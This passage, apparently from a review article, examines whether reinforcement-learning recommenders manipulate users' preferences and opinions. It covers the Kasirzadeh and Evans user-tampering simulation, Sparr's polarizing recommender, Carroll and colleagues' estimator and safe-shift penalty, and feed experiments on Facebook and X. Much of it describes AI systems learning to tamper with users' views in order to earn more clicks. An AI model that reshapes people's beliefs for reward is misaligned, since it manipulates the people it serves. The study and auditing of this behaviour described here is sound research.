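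Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern. Their definition would suggest also training a comparison recommender in a world where opinions stay fixed, which they did not do. The inference still looks sound, because if opinions were fixed, a recommender that had already identified a user as left-wing would gain nothing by spending a quarter of the episode on posts she ignores.

### When tampering pays

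In the paper, the recommender that had learned to tamper earned only about as many clicks as a crude baseline, which showed posts at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had done best. A calculation for the strong left user helps explain why.

Suppose the recommender has already identified which user it is serving. Showing only left-wing posts yields an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Replacing one with a right-wing post loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks, but raises the click probability for later left-wing posts by an average factor of 1.055, from 0.4 to 0.422. At a gain of 0.022 clicks per later post, recovering the loss takes 0.3 ÷ 0.022 = 13.6 posts, or 14 when rounded up. Counting the right-wing post itself, the break-even horizon for a single opposed post is 15 steps, and tampering with this user loses clicks on any shorter horizon.

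Each further opposed post compounds the effect. After k opposed posts, the probability of a click on a left-wing post is 0.4 × 1.055^k, capped at 0.75. The table uses the average factor for every opposed post and compares the results over 30 posts with those from showing only left-wing posts.

| Opposed posts shown first | Later click probability | Clicks given up | Clicks gained afterwards | Net gain | Break-even horizon (steps) |
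|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 23 |

At best, then, tampering raises the total from 12 clicks to about 14.8, or 23%. Beyond eleven opposed posts it runs into the cap and has too few posts left to benefit. (With random factors instead of the average, the best number is closer to ten and the gain slightly smaller.)

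But the trained recommender starts without information about which user it has. Suppose it shows seven posts to profile the user, half of them left-wing and half centrist, followed by eight right-wing posts and fifteen left-wing ones. It would then get about 1.8 + 0.8 + 9.2 = 11.8 clicks on average from the strong left user. About a third of the crude baseline's ten random posts are right-wing, which raises the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts to about 0.48 by accident. If the baseline then shows only the left-wing source, it would average almost the same total, about 11.7 clicks.

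Kasirzadeh and Evans see the similar rewards as a reason for more concern, because training kept arriving at the unsafe policy when a largely harmless one would have done about as well. Their point is fair for this training method. They chose simple Q-learning over the deep version that a large platform would need because the simple version provably converges on the best policy. As Krueger and colleagues note for their own experiments, that guarantee applies when the system can observe the full state, and here the user's opinions are hidden. Even so, a method that searches a small problem this thoroughly can find an advantage of a fraction of a click, which a large system learning from noisy data could easily miss.

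Over a longer horizon of 100 posts, however, showing the strong left user 12 opposed posts followed by 88 left-wing ones would yield about 67 clicks, compared with 40 from left-wing posts alone. Discounting future clicks reduces this advantage. Even with an endless sequence of posts, tampering with this user would increase the discounted total of clicks only if the discount factor γ were above about 0.93.

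The result depends just as much on the polarization factor. If each opposed post raised the user's interest in her own side by 1%, the lowest value the program could draw, the recommender would need 75 later posts to make up for showing one. For tampering to produce a net gain within 30 steps, the increase has to be at least about 2.6% per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to see whether a standard algorithm would discover tampering in an environment that allowed it, and it did. They say they did not set out to model polarization accurately.

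### Whether a planning recommender can be safe

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram and the simulation to argue for a much broader conclusion, that a recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. To plan ahead, such a recommender must keep track of how users respond to its recommendations. Those responses depend on users' opinions, which the recommendations affect. As long as the reward comes from observable behaviour, recommendations can therefore affect the reward by changing users' opinions. A company could prevent this by rewarding something unrelated to engagement or by using a system that doesn't plan ahead, but they consider the first commercially implausible and think the second would defeat the purpose of using reinforcement learning.

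They also argue that remedies other researchers proposed for a related problem won't help. Those remedies are meant to stop a system from tampering with its own reward function, the formula that turns events into points. They require that the thing being protected has no direct effect on the state the system observes. A user's opinions affect that state through clicks, and a recommender that couldn't see clicks would be useless.

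The argument's weak point is the step from the recommender having a means of changing opinions to having a reason to do so. By the paper's definitions, a path through the user's opinions gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive. An instrumental goal also requires that some change of opinion bring in more reward, which the diagram can't establish. In the simulation, this was true by assumption because polarized users clicked more than moderate ones ever would. Whether certain opinions or tastes make real people more profitable to a platform depends on those people and the content on offer. The paper suggests plausible cases, such as a recommender turning people into fans of a singer because her fans post a lot of comments.

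### Manipulation as the stated objective

A designer could also deliberately give a recommender an incentive to manipulate its users. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, inspired by the work on user tampering, Sparr (2022) trained two recommenders that earned points only for clicks on certain political content. One was rewarded for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and the other for clicks on posts in the three categories nearest the centre. A third recommender earned a point for any click, and two untrained recommenders served as comparisons.

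Sparr's simulated users each have a belief score between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and most start in one of two clusters. A post pulls users towards it if it is less than 1 away from their score and pushes them away if it is more than 1 away. A user at 0.3 therefore moves right after seeing a post at either 0.8 or −0.9. Users shift more as they click more, which is meant to represent growing trust in the platform. They click most on posts close to their own position, and if they click too rarely they become dissatisfied and may leave for good.

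Sparr tested each recommender on the same 1,000 simulated users for up to 500 posts:

| Recommender | Share of posts clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written: sample, then show the favourite category | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trained on all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Trained on clicks on extreme posts | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Trained on clicks on moderate posts | 0.51 | 0.23 |

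The recommender trained on extreme posts moved users into two groups, with views near −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed people who leaned slightly to one side posts close to their views, which raised their engagement, and then showed them extreme ones. It did worst with users near the centre, whose views were furthest from either extreme. Close to half of them left the platform, and it moved most of the rest to one extreme or the other.

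Sparr regards the lower engagement and higher losses as a strong argument against using such a system. In the table's averages, though, the polarizing recommender got only one fewer click per hundred posts and lost only three more users per hundred than the one trained on all clicks. These differences are small partly because the simulation's settings place only about 15% of users in the centre category at the start. A company that watched only its overall figures might not notice that it was losing half of its centrist users.

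Depolarizing users was harder than polarizing them. Sparr thinks this is because an opposing post can push people towards an extreme but not towards the centre. This result, like the others, follows from the assumed rule for how beliefs change. Sparr says that the results are not empirical and that many more factors are probably at work in reality.

The recommender trained on all clicks may be the most informative of the five. Although it had a long horizon and could change users' beliefs, Sparr found that it shifted those beliefs little on average. It gathered users more tightly around the two existing clusters, however. The hand-written recommender also gathered users into narrow bands of belief, although it did no planning and only showed each person's favourite category.

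The results probably differ from those of the 30-post simulation because users click differently. In that simulation, a polarized user clicks on up to 75% of posts from her own side. No moderate in the training group clicks that often at the start, so the recommender can get more clicks by polarizing people. In Sparr's environment, the probability of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user. A centrist who sees centrist posts clicks as readily as an extremist who sees extreme ones, and the platform has posts to suit every user. A recommender rewarded for clicks can therefore show people posts that match their current views, and it has little to gain by changing those views. Simulations with hand-written users can't establish which assumption is closer to the truth. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues instead tried to estimate users' reactions from interaction records.

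## Estimating preference shifts from interaction records, 2022

Carroll and colleagues proposed using a platform's records of what it showed users and what they picked to forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. A neural network learns from these records how preferences change, so the researchers don't have to specify this by hand. They still have to assume a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice from a person's preferences and the options shown. They tested the method on simulated users so that they could compare its estimates with the true preferences.

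### From choices to hidden preferences

At each step t, the recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. A vector xₜ (a list of numbers) describes the chosen item, and another vector uₜ describes the user's preferences. The value the user gets from the item is the dot product xₜ·uₜ. Carroll and colleagues call this value "engagement", although in their set-up the recommender can't observe it and a platform could not count it.

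In the experiments, each item and each user's taste is a two-dimensional vector of length one, which can be drawn as a point on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the item and the taste. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues illustrate such a range of tastes with dry journalism at one end and sensationalized news at the other.

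The choice model is a version of the conditional logit, which economists often use to describe choices:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of the slate made up of x) × e^(β x·u)

β controls how reliably the user picks items that suit them. Suppose half the slate matches a user's taste exactly and the other half is orthogonal to it. The user then picks a matching item 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

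The network is a small transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. It takes in the slates and choices up to step t and outputs a belief about the user's preferences at step t + 1, in the form of a probability distribution around the circle. The choice model then converts this belief and the next slate into a probability for each possible choice:

P(next choice | history, next slate) = Σᵤ P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

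The records contain choices but not preferences, and training adjusts the network to make those choices more probable. The network learns to estimate preferences only because its output must pass through the choice model to produce a predicted choice.

To forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed, the researchers repeat four steps:

1. They give the network a user's record and obtain a belief about the user's next preferences.
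2. They draw a slate from the new recommender.
3. They draw a choice at random, using the probabilities from the belief and the choice model.
4. They add the slate and the choice to the record and return to step 1.

Each run produces one possible future. Averaging over many runs gives the expected distribution of preferences at every later step.

The platform's current recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network uses that estimate to predict how the user's preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start. These predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

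### Safe shifts and two baselines

A forecast of how tastes will change leaves open whether the change is bad. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues pick some changes that they are willing to trust, the safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender being tested, uₜ is the user's preferences under that recommender, and vₜ is what those preferences would have been at the same step under the safe shift. E is the average over possible outcomes. The formula scores the same choices by both sets of preferences and takes the difference.

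Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° on the circle, and a recommender shifts them to 270° and then shows her an item there. The item scores 1 under her current preferences and cos 140° = −0.77 under her initial ones, so this step adds 1.77 to D.

D also depends on the items, so it is an imperfect measure of how far preferences have moved. If the user's preferences had shifted from 130° to 80° and she picked an item at 105°, halfway between, the item would score 0.91 under both the old and the new preferences. The step would add nothing to D despite the 50° shift.

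One baseline for vₜ is the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it very crude, because people's tastes change anyway and a system that minimized the distance from their initial preferences would try to prevent this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of scoring by initial preferences. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start.

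Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even give it a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored this way would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues call the other baseline natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see and take in all the content on a platform. No such user exists, so the researchers instead use the changes that a random recommender would produce. This removes the recommender's strategy from the comparison, but a random feed still influences people because it reflects whatever the catalogue contains. On a platform with mostly political videos, a drift towards politics could count as natural. In the simulation, random slates moved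 users from around 130° towards 80°.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) raise a different objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They call the reasoning behind penalizing unnatural shifts promising but the execution lacking, because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a recipe feed brought that about, the result could be far from what a random feed would have produced, and the method would then penalize it. They argue that a recommender needs to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. They acknowledge that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences too.

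In 2024, Carroll and colleagues listed weaknesses in their natural-shift baseline. It does not reward a system for helping people develop beyond where they would have got on their own, and it can still reward unwanted influence, as in the poet's case. They compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, and found that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under one of the most cautious objectives, the only acceptable policy is sometimes to do nothing.

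The 2022 paper proposes using the distance both to flag recommenders for closer inspection and to train them. These criticisms matter more for training, because the penalty discourages welcome changes along with unwanted ones. When the distance is only used for flagging, a person can still decide that a flagged change is harmless.

### Recommenders with and without a penalty

Carroll and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users whose initial preferences were concentrated around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. The users follow an adapted version of an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. At each step, they tend to adopt tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy, while giving weight to the tastes they already have. They expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, so a recommender can shift their preferences by repeatedly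 showing the same kind of content.

Carroll and colleagues also made β depend on a user's position on the circle, with local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near these points choose more consistently and so get more engagement, which makes both points attractors. Under the choice model, a user who sees all content in equal amounts would average engagement of about 0.45 per step at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. The 270° attractor is 140° from where users start, and the 80° attractor is 50° away in the opposite direction. The researchers chose this arrangement so that a long-horizon recommender could gain engagement by changing its users.

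The researchers used the same algorithm to train a myopic recommender (discount factor γ = 0) and a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99). Any extra influence the long-horizon recommender has on users' preferences therefore comes from its longer horizon, so the comparison properly tests whether it pursues that influence.

They also trained versions with a penalty for departing from the two baselines. The penalized objective is total engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural shifts. Substituting the formula for D and collecting terms gives:

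(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × (score by current preferences) + ν₁ × (score by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (score by natural preferences)

The researchers weighted the three scores equally (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). The table shows the results when they trained on the true simulated users and computed the scores with the true rules of preference change. Each distance is the value in the engagement column minus the relevant score.

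| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Summed score | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Penalized long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

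The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49. Judged by users' initial preferences, the value of what they chose fell from 1.99 to −0.08, or about zero. The difference between the two scores, which measures distance from initial preferences, roughly doubled from 3.72 to 7.57. Plots show that the preferences of users of the long-horizon recommender moved away from their starting point and clustered in one region of the circle.

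The myopic recommender had a smaller effect of the same kind, although it was not rewarded for changing users. Its distance of 3.72 is a side effect of catering to users from moment to moment, and planning ahead added the remaining 3.85.

For the penalized long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. A negative value means that the recommended items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Users' preferences had evidently shifted a little, but the recommender kept serving the initial ones. In the plots, preferences stayed closer to both baselines than they did without the penalty.

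With equal weights, the summed score is three times the penalized objective, so the researchers were grading the penalized recommender on the quantity it had been trained to maximize. Its lead of 16.05 to 6.33 shows that the training worked, but it is evidence that users are better off only if one accepts the two baselines.

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that had adopted long-horizon training to raise engagement probably would not.

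The penalized myopic recommender also produced more engagement than the ordinary one (6.20 against 5.71), although only the ordinary one was trained purely for engagement. A system that ignores the future can end up with users who engage more by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of myopic systems under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

### Learned users in place of true ones

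A real company would not know the true rules of preference change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon experiments with the networks they had trained on interaction records. They used 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. They used the networks both as a simulator for training new recommenders and to estimate the scores.

| Long-horizon recommender | True summed score | Estimated summed score | True distance from initial | Estimated distance from initial |
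|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| Unpenalized, trained on learned users | 3.36 | 7.17 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Penalized, trained on learned users | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.13 | 0.84 |

The penalty transferred well from learned users to true ones. A penalized recommender trained only on learned users scored 15.52 with true users, close to the 16.05 from training on true users directly. The estimates also clearly distinguished penalized recommenders from unpenalized ones.

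The estimates preserved the order between penalized and unpenalized recommenders but reversed the order of the two penalized ones, although Carroll and colleagues say that the relative ordering of the recommenders was preserved. Estimated engagement was also lower for the unpenalized recommender trained on true users than for the one trained on learned users (5.58 versus 6.49), although its true engagement was higher (7.49 versus 6.40).

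The largest error in estimated distance was for the unpenalized recommender trained on true users. Its true distance from initial preferences was 7.57, but the estimate was 4.30, or 43% too low. This case most resembles an audit of a working platform, where the recommender has trained on live users and the auditor has only a model learned from records. An auditor who saw 4.30 might conclude that the recommender was only a little worse than the myopic one, whose true distance was 3.72.

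One likely reason is that the recommender produced user histories that were rare in the training records. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts depend on how well the network handles unfamiliar histories, and they hope that real platforms will have data from many different recommenders.

The study's own records made the natural-shift baseline easier to estimate. Half came from a recommender that picked kinds of slate at random, and half from one that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. The network could forecast drift under a random recommender quite accurately, but it had been trained on a lot of similar data. A commercial platform's records come mainly from feeds tuned for engagement, so the baseline would probably be among the hardest things to estimate from them.

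The team also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β around the circle. With a moderate error, the network predicted preferences about as well as exact calculation with the true dynamics. Larger errors made it worse at predicting both preferences and held-out choices. A platform can check the choice predictions without knowing anyone's preferences.

That is encouraging, but the incorrect model was still a logit, with the wrong β. The test did not include people who choose for some other reason, such as the student who clicks on political articles because his friends are in the cover photos.

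### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

Suppose a viewer picks cooking over politics 73% of the time in January and 98% of the time in June, from the same two-item menu. Under a logit model, the probability depends only on the product of β, which reflects how carefully she chooses, and the difference in value between the two videos. That product has risen from 1 to 4. Her preference for cooking may have become four times as strong, or it may be unchanged while β has quadrupled. More clicks on this menu would measure the product more precisely but could not separate its two parts.

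The simulation avoids this ambiguity because the researchers fixed the length of every preference vector at one and supplied a value of β for every point on the circle. Both choices are assumptions about people that researchers have to make before looking at the records.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of the point. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Trivially, a planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. A viewer who always picks politics may love it and choose well, or hate it and reliably choose the worst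 option. The result holds even if the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so collecting more behavioural data can't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such ties can't be settled by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. The viewer who hates politics and chooses badly takes about as long to describe as the one who loves it and chooses well. Describing a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way is simpler than giving any realistic account of human wants and errors. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, because how simple a description is depends on the language used to write it. They conclude that an observer needs some normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't come from observation alone.

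A check on held-out choices can therefore reject a choice model that predicts badly, but it can't decide between two models that predict equally well and imply different preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences might produce identical choices. This caused no trouble in their simulation, because the mathematical form they had given the beliefs was enough to recover good ones.

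They also considered learning the choice model and the rules of preference change together. They say the standard algorithm for this kind of problem assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and that neither assumption is likely to hold for people. A platform could instead forecast only behaviour, but that would not estimate a preference shift.

### Estimates from real platforms

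No published study appears to have applied this estimator to a real platform's logs. The closest work uses barrier-to-exit, a measure from *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019). It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed. Rakova and Chowdhury calculated it from film ratings on MovieLens. They could not include the site's recommendations, because those were not public.

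Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the barrier-to-exit measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each user and category, such as thrillers, he calculated a score for each period by adding up the user's ratings, weighted by how well each book fitted the category. He then set upper and lower thresholds two standard deviations from the user's recent average. When a user's score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, the barrier-to-exit is the sum of the scores in between. A user who rates many more thrillers while losing interest in them therefore has a higher barrier.

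The raw data contained about 51 million ratings from 15 million users, but only about 50,000 users had rated enough books and changed enough for the measure to apply. Among these users, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years, after adjustment for how many books they had rated.

Rystrøm says this is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation. The users were unusually active, and ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. The measure also leaves out the people who would matter most for testing the theory, since anyone the recommender kept in a category never crossed the lower threshold. And with no comparison group, the trend could equally reflect a growing catalogue or changing habits among reviewers, rather than a preference shift induced by the recommender.

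Changes in a recommender's interaction records do not necessarily reflect changes in its users' preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that imbalances in training data can bias recommendations even when preferences stay fixed. A live experiment can help separate the two, provided it measures preference change. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tested ways to counter preference amplification on a large video recommender. Reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%, but engagement does not show whether preferences had changed.

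Two later studies show how much of the necessary data exists. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) finds that TikTok users' topics of interest change frequently and never settle, but it has no comparison that would show how much of this change is caused by TikTok. Its model used the content of videos to predict, with 70% accuracy, whether someone would watch more than 10% of a video. Real choices are noisy, which makes it harder to infer the preferences behind them.

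*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) uses logs from a mobile news app for the first six months of 2026. The logs include both the recommended lists and the clicks, the two inputs the 2022 estimator needs. The app asks new users to state their interests and lets them revise these later, but the data contain only each user's current profile, so they can't show how stated preferences changed. A platform with records like these could train the estimator on them, then give a small group of users a random feed and check whether their choices shifted as the estimator predicted.

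## Feed experiments and political attitudes, 2023 to 2026

Several teams have randomly assigned real users to different feeds for weeks or months and compared their survey answers with those of people who kept their usual feed. The largest recent experiments asked about politics instead of tastes, and such surveys mostly measure beliefs and stated attitudes rather than preferences. The first results, published in 2023, showed almost no effect. Later experiments have found small effects that seem to depend on what the researchers changed and which feed people had used before.

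### Facebook feeds during the 2020 election

Meta and a group of outside academics ran experiments with consenting US users around the November 2020 presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, newest posts first, for three months. In a second experiment, they removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Princeton University (2023) reports that 23,000 people received those feeds.

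Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become less partisan when they see less from their own side. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's political leaning. For the treatment group, the researchers demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, Pages and Groups with the same leaning as the user. The experiment included 23,377 users and ran from 24 September to 23 December.

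All three changes clearly affected what people saw. The table combines figures from Nyhan and colleagues, Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), and the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

| Content of Facebook feeds | Usual feed | Chronological | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
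| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| From untrustworthy sources, relative to usual | – | +69% | −31% | −28% |

(The last figure covers only sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.)

The chronological feed also contained 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time a day on the platform than those with the usual feed. The chronological group spent 37% more time than the average US monthly user, and the usual-feed group spent 73% more. According to Iyer, people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them replaced one recommender with another.

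The chronological feed did not significantly affect political knowledge, how much people disagreed about issues, or affective polarization (liking one's own party and disliking the other). Removing reshared posts did not significantly change political attitudes either, although people knew less about the news.

Nyhan and colleagues chose eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. For seven of them, the estimated effect was at most 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. For the eighth, a measure of vote choice and views of candidates, the estimate was 0.056 standard deviations towards slightly more partisan answers, but it was not statistically significant. The team says it can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. It also tested 272 subgroup effects and found none that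 were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

People in the treatment group saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to, comment on or reshare those they did see. Scarcity may have made them keener, but the rate could also have risen without any change in their tastes. The researchers demoted these posts without deleting them, so the ones that still reached people were probably those with the highest scores to begin with.

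### Disputes over the null results

The best-known criticism concerns the chronological-feed experiment's control group. Around the start of November 2020, according to University College Dublin, Meta began making 63 "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, describes them as temporary emergency steps to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily. In September 2024, five social scientists published a letter in *Science* objecting that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. The journal's editors wrote that the changes may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

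The objection is strongest for the 69% rise in untrustworthy content. If Meta had reduced such content in the ranked feed for the election, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in an ordinary month. The measures' effect on the attitude results is less clear. They may have hidden a polarizing effect that Facebook's ranking normally has, but nobody measured attitudes under the normal ranking at the same time.

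This problem probably affects the like-minded experiment less. Both of its groups had ranked feeds, so both presumably received the emergency changes. The difference in like-minded content between the groups stayed fairly steady, except during a technical fault on 2 and 3 November.

Critics have also questioned Meta's part in the research. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, is quoted by Iyer as saying that Meta influenced the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Nyhan and colleagues reply that the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. These safeguards are better at protecting the reported results from Meta's influence than the choice of research questions.

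A chronological feed may also have been the wrong alternative to test. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* notes that it was never described as a reasonable option in Facebook's leaked internal documents, partly because the posts available to a modern feed only work well together when ranked. A null result for a chronological feed therefore leaves other ranking methods untested.

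The groups were not fully separate either, since people with chronological feeds still saw what friends with ranked feeds shared. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues add that ranking may change what people write. If angry posts get more attention, users learn to write them, and even people with chronological feeds then see angrier posts.

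Milli and colleagues also surveyed people about individual tweets. After reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, people tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other than they did after reading tweets from a chronological feed. The researchers say it is unclear whether the effect lasts. A feed could produce many such small reactions without changing how people feel about the parties three months later.

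### Removing an algorithm after years of use

Participants in the Meta experiments had already used Facebook or Instagram, many of them presumably for years. If ranking changes people's views mainly when they first encounter it, removing it later may not reverse the change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or those that build up over years. They also say that reducing like-minded content might lower polarization less than increasing such content would raise it. They chose to reduce it for ethical reasons.

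The researchers looked for a difference between recent and long-time Facebook users and found none. This is some evidence against a large effect that builds up with every year of use. But if most of the change happened in the first few months, people who had used Facebook for three years would look the same as people who had used it for twelve.

Stroud and Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, offered several possible explanations for the null results. Three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people get information from many other places. Nyhan and colleagues add that politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, at 6.9% for the median user.

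Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change by showing people slanted YouTube recommendations. They found limited effects on polarization, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. This makes it less likely that the Meta results were null only because the researchers removed partisan content rather than adding it. But the exposure was short, so the effect of using a slanted recommender at home for weeks is still unknown. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, also class the work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

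### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in one experiment. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological "Following" tab, with posts from accounts they followed, and a "For you" tab, where an algorithm reordered posts and added some from other accounts. The researchers could therefore assign people to either tab without X's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them $2.50 to stay on their assigned feed and return for a second survey, on average seven weeks later.

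The main sample consists of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had used the algorithmic one, which was X's default. Random assignment within each group created four sets of people:

- 626 stayed on the chronological feed.
- 580 moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one.
- 1,918 stayed on the algorithmic feed.
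- 1,841 moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

The experiment therefore estimates the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing the first two sets, and the effect of switching it off by comparing the last two. The table shows the raw averages. Differences are in percentage points and may not match exactly because the averages are rounded.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Difference | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off | Difference |
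|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |

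All five differences from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. (The row on policy priorities averages a score of 0, a third, two thirds or 1 for each person, based on issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, so its 4.7 points are not a share of people who changed their minds.)

When a survey has many questions, answers to some are likely to differ by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). This effect is about six times the largest effect of removing emotional posts from Facebook feeds in 2012, and about a sixth of the effect of a made-up rating on how people rated a sitcom.

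Chance also doesn't easily explain the asymmetry between switching on and switching off. The index rose by 0.02 in the group that switched off, but it should have fallen by about 0.12 if switching off reversed the effect of switching on. Based on the published p-values, the gap between the actual and expected changes is about 2.9 standard errors.

Party identification and affective polarization did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are harder to change in a few weeks. The Meta experiments focused on such attitudes, while the effects on X appeared in views about current events. This may explain some of the difference between the studies' results.

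### Accounts that people went on following

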